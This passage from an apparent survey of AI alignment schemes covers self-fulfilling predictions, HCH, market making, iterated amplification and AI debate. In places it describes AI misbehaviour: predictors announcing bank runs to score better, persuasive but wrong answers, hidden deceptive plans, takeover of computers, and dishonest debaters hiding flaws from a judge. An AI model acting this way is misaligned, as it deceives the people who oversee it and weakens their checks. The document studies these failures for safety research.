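A predictor might also choose its fixed point, or even an inaccurate prediction, to improve its score. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting your true belief gives the best expected score. This is guaranteed only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best-scoring report is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists.

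In the bank example, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82 under the quadratic rule, one of the standard proper rules. The rule therefore doesn't favor the forecast under which the bank is likely to survive. Announcing that a run is certain raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.892, the highest available. A predictor that takes its own influence into account and maximizes only its score would announce the run.

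With two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events, the designers of a scoring rule can make the best report as accurate as they like. But the rule is impractical because it must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no rule can make the best report arbitrarily accurate when there are three or more outcomes, and answers in ordinary language have vastly more than three possible values.

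In HCHᴾ, P predicts what a human, H, will say after consulting P's own predictions, so by design P influences the answers it predicts. A P that optimizes accuracy over all its predictions together can score better by giving H answers that make H's next answer easy to guess. Hubinger mentions that such a model might make its outputs simpler, and so less useful. For example, P might answer "about 20%" every time the statistician asks about dropouts, because the statistician reliably repeats it.

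### Ways to break the loop

One remedy is for the developer to record what H says after consulting the current model, treat those answers as fixed, and train the next model to match them, so that the model gets no credit for influencing H. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a stable end point of this kind of training is an honest fixed point, and that which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting values, not on a search for a high score. They find something similar for prediction markets, where the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader is small. Training this way removes a motive for manipulation, but an accident can still lead to the 7% solution, as in the toy model.

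*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is trained to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The developer hides a small random share of the answers until the outcome is known and trains only on those cases. In HCH, this would mean hiding the model's answer to the question H is working on, while still letting H consult the model about other questions.

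*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein) describes a leak in this scheme. People who can't see an answer they want will ask again in different words. If the developer hides the reply to "Is the trial large enough?" but H gets a reply to "Does the trial need more patients?", H still learns the model's opinion. Several such oracles can also recreate the loop between them. In one example, OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that predicts semiconductor prices as if its own answer were hidden. Each oracle still expects the world to see the other's answer, so each has to predict the other's answer, and the only stable pairs of predictions are again fixed points.

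Hudson and Treutlein also consider replacing every reference to the oracle's own predictions with the output of a much simpler oracle. The recursion then stops after one step, so there is a single answer. For HCH, this amounts to cutting off the tree and giving the lowest level a fixed, simple machine. The answers depend on which simple machine the developer picks, and Hudson and Treutlein leave that choice open.

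A model may also ignore its own influence without any special effort. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that ordinary pretraining on human text leads to this, because the text existed before the model and the model cannot change it. The argument partly fails once the training data includes text that models have written or influenced. Training towards HCH is an extreme case, since H consults the model while producing the data.

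Recursion is much less worrying if it ends in a fact. In Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, a model asked in September who will win an election learns to predict its own October forecast, and in October it learns to predict the November result. HCH has no such result. Its closest equivalent is the set of answers H can give unaided, so how well grounded the tree is depends on how good those answers are.

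### Market making: the belief that no argument would change

Hubinger's market making uses a different kind of fixed point as its target. A model M tries to predict what H will believe in the end, after hearing every relevant argument. A second model, Adv, tries to upset that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the training goes as follows:

1. M states the probability that H will finally answer yes.
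2. Adv writes an argument meant to move H as far as possible from that figure.
3. M sees the argument and makes a new prediction, and Adv earns more the further the prediction moves.
4. The steps repeat until M's predictions stop changing. H then gives a final answer, and training scores all of M's predictions against it.

Afterwards the developer keeps M and discards Adv. Suppose M starts at 70% for "the trial is well designed". Adv presents the argument that the doctors could guess which patients had the placebo, and M drops to 30%. Adv's best move is then to argue the opposite side, perhaps by presenting the fact that a machine took all the blood pressure readings, and M rises to 60%. If M is good enough, it predicts the whole exchange and outputs 60% immediately.

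The name "market making" comes from an analogy with prediction markets. If traders could influence an event and the price still held steady, the price must already reflect everything they might do. In Hubinger's scheme, the traders' actions are arguments, and a steady price is an estimate of H's reflective equilibrium. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models that trade by offering evidence or reasoning. Its price is meant to represent the models' collective belief about the truth, so success wouldn't show that M can find a human's reflective equilibrium.

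A belief can also be stable for bad reasons. One commenter pointed out that Adv's first argument might persuade H not to read any others. M's predictions would then stop changing immediately. Another commenter gave the example of a message telling H to run out of the room.

The process may also not always reach a stable end. In a third objection, H must estimate how many of a large number of coins are heads but can look at only one coin at a time. H counts the heads seen so far and adds half the number of unseen coins. If Adv reveals one random coin per turn, each coin moves the estimate by half a head, and Adv gets a reward every time. Adv would get nothing if M gave the true total from the start, so it has an incentive to keep M from learning that total. Hubinger replied that his scheme needs a myopic Adv, which picks the best argument against the current M and ignores how its habits shape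 what M learns. He conceded that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a model, and his critic still doubted that the training would converge on the truth.

Here too, it matters that answers are defended using answers to smaller questions. Suppose H can add only two numbers and wants the sum of a long list. Hubinger's solution lets Adv quote M's answers for each half of the list, which H then adds. H can check M's answers for single numbers, so those have to be right, and therefore so do the answers for pairs, and so on up to the whole list. But Adv's arguments can also be circular. Adv could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by quoting M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. H would catch this in one-digit arithmetic but perhaps not in a long calculation. Outside arithmetic, it is also hard to tell which claims are simpler, as it is with HCH.

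Some questions may take longer to settle than any in the training data. A commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question that people have thought about for centuries without reaching equilibrium. The commenter asked what would happen if M got a question that was as hard for H. If training always stopped after a fixed number of arguments, M would learn to predict whatever H happened to think at that point, which could be close to random. Hubinger intended training to continue until M's predictions converge. He said that M's behavior on a question that takes longer to converge than any it had seen depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

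## Iterated amplification: training a model towards HCH

Applying F even once would require asking H every possible question, which no developer can do. Iterated amplification, Christiano's method for training a model towards HCH, replaces the lookup table with a model. The model learns from H's answers to a sample of questions and has to generalize to the rest.

### The loop

Write Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to a model M, so that Amp(M)(q) = H(q, M). The simplest version of the method goes like this:

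1. Start with a weak model, M₀, whose answers can be random.
2. Draw a sample of questions. H answers each one and may put sub-questions to M₀. This step is amplification.
3. Train a new model, M₁, to produce H's answers directly from the questions, with nobody to consult. This step is distillation.
4. Go back to step 2 with M₁ in place of M₀.

In the first round M₀ is no help, so M₁ learns only what the statistician can answer alone, such as how many of 70 patients remain if 20% drop out. In the second round the statistician can leave those questions to M₁ and work on harder ones, and M₂ learns from the resulting answers. If every round of training were perfect, M₁ would reproduce one person, M₂ a tree with two levels, and M₁₀ the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people in cousin_it's example. Nobody has to run that tree, because the model's replies replace everyone below the top level. With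 5,000 questions per round and a day for each, ten rounds take 50,000 days of human work.

Suppose the model eventually stops changing, so that each round returns the same M it started with. If training is perfect, M now gives exactly the answers that H gives when consulting M:

M(q) = H(q, M)

This is the HCH equation with M in place of HCH, so M is a fixed point, though possibly one of several. This conclusion depends on the assumption of perfect training. Without it, a model can also stop changing because it is too small to learn more, or because the sample never includes the questions it gets wrong, and it may then be far from any solution of the HCH equation.

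### The 2018 experiment

The loop might fail to improve the model, since the model learns from answers that depend on its own earlier mistakes. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), using five puzzles with known solutions. A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human, H.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
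|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is item x after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if its definition uses other variables? | Find the values of those variables first | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern with gaps add up to? | Put 0, then 1, in the first gap and add the two sums | 10,000 |
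| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

In the first task, a fixed shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position. To find where an item is after 13 shuffles, H asks the model where it is after 6, asks where an item in that position is after 6 more, and then looks up where the last shuffle moves it. H can always look up single facts like this correctly. The number of shuffles was below 64, so at most five halvings reduce any question to a single shuffle.

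If H were a person, calling it often would take a lot of human time, so the researchers trained a second model, H′, to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. Four processes ran in parallel. The first recorded H working with the current model, X, and the second trained H′ on those records. The third had H′ and X answer a large number of new questions together, and the fourth trained X on the answers. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64, getting larger whenever X could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

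X learned all five tasks. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H shown in the table, because dividing a puzzle is much easier to learn than solving it. But it took somewhat more training steps than direct training and about twice the computation per question.

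Two details are relevant to the problem of fixed points. When H′ consulted the model, it used an average of X over the last 1,000 training batches, since early tests suggested that this made training more stable. Mixing earlier models damped the contrarian's swings in much the same way. In the shortest-path task, H breaks Kennaway's rule about smaller questions. When asked for the first step from x to y, H asks the model the same question. It then sometimes tries a random neighbor of x as well, and keeps whichever is closer to y according to the model's output. Repeating the question does no harm here because H can check itself whether two points are adjacent, and because the random neighbors keep introducing candidates that the model didn't supply.

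The method resembles AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by training on the results of its own search. In AlphaZero's case the rules of the game determine who won, whereas X has no standard outside H, so it is encouraging that the loop was stable. But this H divided every puzzle correctly, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messier divisions people would make. Training also has to cover every sub-question that H might ask, as well as the questions a developer cares about. This was easier with the puzzles because their sub-questions were of the same kind as the originals, whereas a statistician who starts with a drug trial may end up asking about almost anything.

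### Imitation or approval

Step 3 of the loop can use reward instead of imitation. In this version, called approval-based amplification, H consults the model when scoring its answers. Let S(q, a, M) be the score that H gives to answer a after consulting M. A model that this version of the loop no longer changes satisfies

M(q) = the answer a with the highest S(q, a, M)

This is the reward version of HCH, max-HCHᴬ, with a perfect learner in place of A. Hubinger derives its structure by tracing the rounds backwards. The newest model maximizes the approval of an H who consults the previous model, which maximized the approval of an H who consulted the one before, and so on. The result is a tree of people like HCH, but with an approval-maximizer between each person and the next.

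These maximizers can find good answers that no person in the tree would have thought of, but they can also find answers that are merely persuasive. Hubinger warns that the damage from merely persuasive answers may stay hidden. People notice bad ideas that fail quickly in practice, but if the ideas take years to fail, approval training will look better than it is.

Approval training can recover HCH as its target if H writes an answer before seeing the model's and then scores only how close the two are. Hubinger is skeptical of this, because H still reads the model's answer before giving a score, and reading it may change H's mind about what counts as close.

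A commenter on Hubinger's comparison pointed out that HCH could also have all the problems of approval training, even though its tree is made only of people, if those people searched through possible texts for the one they would rate highest. Working rules could forbid such searches, but the commenter worried that many problems might be impossible to solve without searching this way.

Christiano and Ought nevertheless moved from imitation towards approval, according to another commenter who had corresponded with them. One reason, according to William Saunders, who took part in that correspondence, was that approval was easier to test with human participants because the trees could be smaller. Saunders himself leaned towards using imitation wherever possible. Christiano's reason concerned the limits of the model being trained, which become a bigger problem as amplification succeeds.

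Other plans change only what the amplified H provides. *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* treats four of them as variants of one loop, in which the next model learns to imitate the amplified H, seek its approval, maximize a reward function it specifies (recursive reward modelling), or win debates.

### How errors compound

Suppose each question needs three sub-answers, all of which have to be right, and the model copies H's answer correctly 99% of the time. Questions that H can answer unaided then come out right 99% of the time. For questions one level up, the figure is 0.99 × 0.99³, or 96%. In general, if a is the accuracy at one level, the accuracy at the next is

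0.99 × a³

Accuracy at the next four levels is 88%, 67%, 30% and 3%, so a model that copies almost perfectly is almost always wrong by the fifth level of subdivision.

H can counter this by putting each sub-question to the model three times and taking the majority answer. Accuracy then stays at about 98.9% however many levels there are, but each question takes nine calls instead of three. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls this kind of remedy reliability amplification. As in the toy model, the votes have to be independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, accuracy falls to 3% as before.

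The 2018 experiment showed a mild form of the effect. X was always slightly less accurate than the combination of H′ and X it was learning from, and that combination was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level simpler. With about five levels, the loss was tolerable. H returned a question mark when the model's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, which stopped some errors from passing up the tree as answers.

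Distillation may even remove some errors. A programmer who later got the 2018 experiment's code running again, with a tiny model and easy tasks, added a way to make the overseer fail. The model learned to be more reliable than the overseer. Random mistakes presumably average out over many examples, so the model learns the usual answer. Systematic mistakes wouldn't average out, and such a small experiment is weak evidence of how common they would be.

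A slight distortion of H's values would be this kind of systematic mistake. If each new model gives slightly less weight than the last to whether patients gave proper consent, a vote among copies won't correct the error, and after 100 rounds the difference could be large. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that imitation alone has this problem. In Christiano's full plan, imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance comes from rewarding the model for explaining its reasoning to the amplified H, who audits a random share of the explanations very thoroughly.

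The plan also depends on what kind of trait passes from one model to the next. Christiano hoped to pass on corrigibility, which here means a disposition to help the overseer, to worry about having misunderstood, and to ask when in doubt. He thought that a somewhat corrigible model would want to become more corrigible. If he is right, each round shrinks the error it inherits, as in the toy model when its slope is below 1, and small losses in copying don't matter much. Otherwise, the errors build up as in the example above. According to the FAQ, Christiano had strong intuitions about this but no proof, and he would be far more pessimistic about the entire agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be robust.

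### When H becomes too good to imitate

An H with thousands of capable assistants may give answers that the model can't learn to reproduce. Christiano raised this objection to pure imitation, according to the commenter on Hubinger's post. He argued that once the overseer exceeds the capacity of the model being trained, getting as close as possible to HCH no longer gives good results unless developers have a rather sophisticated notion of "close".

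For example, suppose the amplified statistician calls 70% of trial protocols sound and 30% unsound, for reasons too subtle for the model to pick up. A model that learns to predict these verdicts, and then samples from its predictions, will call a random 30% of protocols unsound, so it will disagree with the statistician in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. Always answering "sound" would reduce the disagreement to 30%. Answering "I can't tell" would mislead nobody, but the model doesn't learn this by imitation because the statistician never says it. The model may well learn the statistician's confident tone, since tone is easy to copy.

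Approval training avoids this problem because the model gets credit for the best answer it can give. As an alternative, the commenter suggested that the overseer teach at the model's level, making the answers gradually harder and reducing the difficulty whenever the model stops learning. Christiano did not reply to this suggestion.

The overseer also has to be much stronger than the model it supervises. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the loop as two steps forward and one step back: the new model should be stronger than the old one but much weaker than the old one amplified, so that the amplified H can recognize any subversive plan the new model makes. But if the gap is too large, the model can't learn from the overseer. Nobody has shown that one size of gap meets both requirements at every stage of training.

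### Yudkowsky on imperfect copies

In his 2018 critique, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies in the text, Yudkowsky grants that exact imitation would be valuable. A reinforcement learner can satisfy any test a developer writes and also do something else. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory chips to send cellphone signals. A developer can easily check that the program solves the cube, but would find it very hard to check that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a decent person wouldn't have this problem, because its work would have only the properties of the person's own work.

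But people are hard to imitate exactly. Beating Shusaku, the great nineteenth-century Go player, takes less skill than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that could imitate people perfectly would already be a superintelligence, so developers would have to build a dangerous system before they could build the safe one.

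How far an inexact copy of a person can be trusted depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would largely trust an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber. If the copy's output is only close to the original's by some numerical measure, he expects the protection to disappear quickly against a clever adversary. If the standard is that no human can tell the copy from a person, it gives no protection against harms that humans can't detect.

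Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He put his hopes in a smarter overseer with enough insight into the model's thinking to notice when an action serves a hidden purpose, and in techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he wrote, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. This is a significant concession, because it makes the safety of the trained model depend much more on methods for inspecting it than on the fact that HCH consists of people.

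The dispute came up again in a later online discussion, which used a trustworthy man called Bob as an example. Yudkowsky argued that nobody will have copies of Bob good enough to do the work of an army of Bobs until many years after the world has ended in some other way. In his view, the copies that people can make sooner will be imperfect, and will kill everyone if people scale them up to do vast amounts of work.

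Hubinger replied that this is right about plain imitation. A model that behaves like Bob may be pursuing an unrelated objective that happens to produce the same behavior, and such a model isn't safe to amplify or, probably, even to train. He wants a model whose actual objective is to write what the amplified Bob would write. Most agents with that objective would also be dangerous, since they could imitate Bob better by taking over more computers. But Hubinger thinks a fairly simple kind of agent wouldn't be, because its objective covers only its own outputs and not the state of the world, which gives it no reason to acquire more computers. This requires the model to have a concept of its own output that stays stable whatever else it learns about the world, and he thinks any powerful model could have one.

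This describes an imitator that would be safe if someone had it. Yudkowsky's objection is mostly about how to get one, and Hubinger says only that a lot of work on that would remain. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger proposed having H inspect each new model for signs of deception, with the previous model's help. He also noted that the inspection could fail even with H in the stronger position, because hiding a deceptive plan may be easier than finding one. Both of them could be right, since a safe imitator may exist that ordinary training may still not find.

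### Where the work stands

In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, Christiano wrote that the approach of Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". Leike planned to train models with recursive reward modelling, which also divides tasks and uses each model to help train the next. According to Christiano, the safety of this approach rests instead on claims about offense and defense between teams of weak agents and strong ones. Leike framed the issue as whether a smart model could slip malicious code past a motivated human assisted by a similarly smart model. A developer could test this by experiment, without determining what HCH would conclude.

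Christiano also thought iterated amplification and debate were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on himself. But he didn't think the approach had been abandoned, because he saw dividing up tasks as a core part of the default alignment plan at all the big labs. His only regret was working on it as early as GPT-3, when the models weren't ready.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a recent method from Google DeepMind, is related to approval training. David Lindner, a research scientist there, discusses it in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA addresses models that learn multi-step plans to exploit their reward. It trains each action on a human's judgment of whether the action is generally good, so later payoffs don't add to the model's reward. MONA therefore relies on H's foresight instead of the model's, as approval-based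 amplification does for a single answer. In both, the result can only be as good as the human judgment behind the approval.

The mechanics of the loop also appear in work that involves no human. *Recursive language models* are systems that call themselves on parts of a task, and *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes training a small one. The researchers collected records of a 480-billion-parameter model working recursively, filtered them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those that remained. Training took only 48 hours of processor time and improved the small model's performance substantially. This suggests that distilling recursive work takes little compute, at least from a much larger teacher and for a single round, but it doesn't test amplified human judgment.

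*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists iterated amplification, along with AI critics and debate, among the proposed ways of using AI to extend human oversight. It says it is an open question which tasks can usefully be divided and how to keep the purpose of the oversight intact when they are. The 2018 experiment left the same question to future work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now has a different plan. One of its researchers describes it as recording the structure that a model gains during training and using that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. Because the estimate comes from the model's internal workings instead of samples of its behavior, it could in principle reveal a danger that had never appeared in a test.

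This plan also needs a target, which the researcher lists among its ingredients as "something to align to". The target would be a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs. HCH was an attempt to define something very like that. The researcher prefers a more modest kind of indirect normativity, in which the AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. ARC has recently spent very little time on defining a target, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

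## Debate: the answer that wins when both sides play their best

Debate gives H two AI systems that compete, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes, whereas the helpers in HCH and iterated amplification are supposed to cooperate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe in *AI safety via debate* (2018) how they found the method while trying to understand amplification better. The procedural target is the answer a debater gives when both sides play as well as possible.

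### The game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge, who is H. The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. H reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater only tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

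H's instructions might be to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and trains on the results, as AlphaZero did with Go. After training, the model can state its answer in step 2 and stop, without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and H prefers Bali. Alice then points out that H's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, so neither lists the beaches and temperatures an ordinary discussion would include. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule makes sense at equilibrium, where Alice has already considered Hawaii before naming Alaska, though it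 would be strange for two people trying to learn from each other.

The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, Alice can't do better than to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as a claim to test in each setting, and researchers have since tested it with people and with language models.

The target can be written as

T(q) = the answer that a debater gives to q at equilibrium

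Equilibrium here means Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game with finitely many possible messages, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff, so debate has no direct counterpart to the toy model of HCH with its three solutions. But equilibria with the same payoff can still produce different answers. If the debate is too short for Bob to expose a lie, Alice may be able to win with either answer, and the definition doesn't determine which one is the target. If H believes something false and nothing Bob could say would change that, the false answer wins at equilibrium.

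### What a limited judge can settle

To find out how far debate could extend H's reach, Irving and colleagues replace H with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. On its own, this H solves the problems in P. If a model proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, H can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins if she has a statement x such that H sides with her whatever Bob replies:

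∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This reads "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts". Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Hubinger's first proof established for weak HCH. The result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

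For example, there are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after ten splits they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which H can check. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits, but a debate over that range needs only 100 splits, and H only has to do some addition and test one number.

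A debate of this kind follows one path through a tree much like HCH's. In the ten-level tree where each person asks ten questions, Alice answers the top question and the ten below it, Bob disputes one of the ten, and Alice supports that answer with ten more. By the time they reach the bottom, they have visited ten of the tree's 1,111,111,111 positions. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is good evidence about which moves were best.

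Debate also has an advantage over basic amplification, in which H has to think of the sub-questions that would reveal a bad answer. An amplification tree that finds the best vacation spot by comparing two at a time has to get deeper as the list of spots gets longer. A debate needs only two statements, because Bob can name a better place.

But Bob has to know which of Alice's ten sub-answers is false. With unlimited computing power, he can work it out. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and didn't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE, but they hoped real debaters could find the flaws that mattered.

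### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this hope had been too optimistic. Human debaters arguing about physics problems could often build a false argument in which the mistake was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps are wrong, and there are too many steps to find a wrong one by checking at random. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

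An honest argument can look almost exactly like a dishonest one. It may be long, and it may fail if a single step is wrong, so a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. Every step H checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step H checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, picks a number X, and asserts that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which one. In this case the honest debater could probably explain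 to H why the search for factors is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw nothing that would expose the dishonest ones.

In general, a debater can support a false answer with a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, and then repeat this many times. In formal logic, a debater defending a false statement F can choose such a claim A and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. With a small change, the debater can split each of these assertions into two in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

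Barnes and Christiano had already fixed several other weaknesses in the game. For example, a debater could use a word vaguely and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which one would win. Their remedy, cross-examination, saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. It doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reveal it under questioning.

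Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in the complexity class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full. They thought this a serious restriction, because experts are often rightly confident of things that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. For example, a statistician who has spent years looking at trials may see at a glance that a new trial's results look wrong. Barnes and Christiano suspected that iterated amplification had the same limitation.

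They did leave two openings. H can trust an argument small enough to check thoroughly. H can also trust an argument so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong, because a few random checks would then probably find a wrong step. Theorists have since built protocols based on both ideas.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on arguments that a debater can write out completely. In the simplest version, Alice writes down every step of an argument that a person could check. Bob goes through the steps and names one he disputes, and H judges only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can read every step and find the bad one.

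"Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. If a model drafts a long legal contract, for example, a person reads only a small, fixed number of its sentences. When human judgments vary at random, the honest side's probability of winning is above one half by a fixed margin, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote out their main theorem for this case in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

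The theorems treat human judgment as a black box, which anyone can question but nobody can see inside. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a limited judge can check the claims of one all-powerful prover by questioning it, but the theorem fails for computations that consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again, which is one reason to have two debaters. In training, the debaters would predict human judgments themselves, so only the judge's questions would take up a person's time.

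The drawback is that the written argument a person can check may be far longer than the reasoning the AI needed to reach its answer, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later discussion of these protocols. If the argument's length were the cube of the reasoning's, 1,000 steps of reasoning would become a billion steps of writing. To avoid writing it all out, the debaters have to explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of flaws that neither can find.

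### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The revised version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, works like this:

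1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns these into a result for the original question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
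5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, H's answer takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gives the original claim a probability of 30%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. If Alice says that 30% was too low, she gains 0.5 on average, multiplied by the round's weight, which is higher in later rounds. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

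Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice chooses a subclaim to continue with, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

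But Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If all ten subclaims are true and the original claim needs every one of them, Bob can again say that exactly one is false, giving each a 90% chance of being true. Each probability is only 10 points off, but together they imply that the original claim is certainly false. An honest Alice can't earn enough by pointing out such small errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is only 4, because Bob would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some of the true ones to overturn the result. If Alice has no stable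 argument, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response to it. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers, by repeatedly playing her against herself. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if she nearly always has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. The guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so she could still be wrong about any particular one.

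The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a way to train him. Constructing him step by step would require knowing the true answers in advance. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and later joined as authors.

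### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later paper by Li, Xun and Chen with Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to continue with. At the end of the debate, H checks one answer.

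Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that does social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the claim that most papers support it is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of those 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking a paper she is wrong about.

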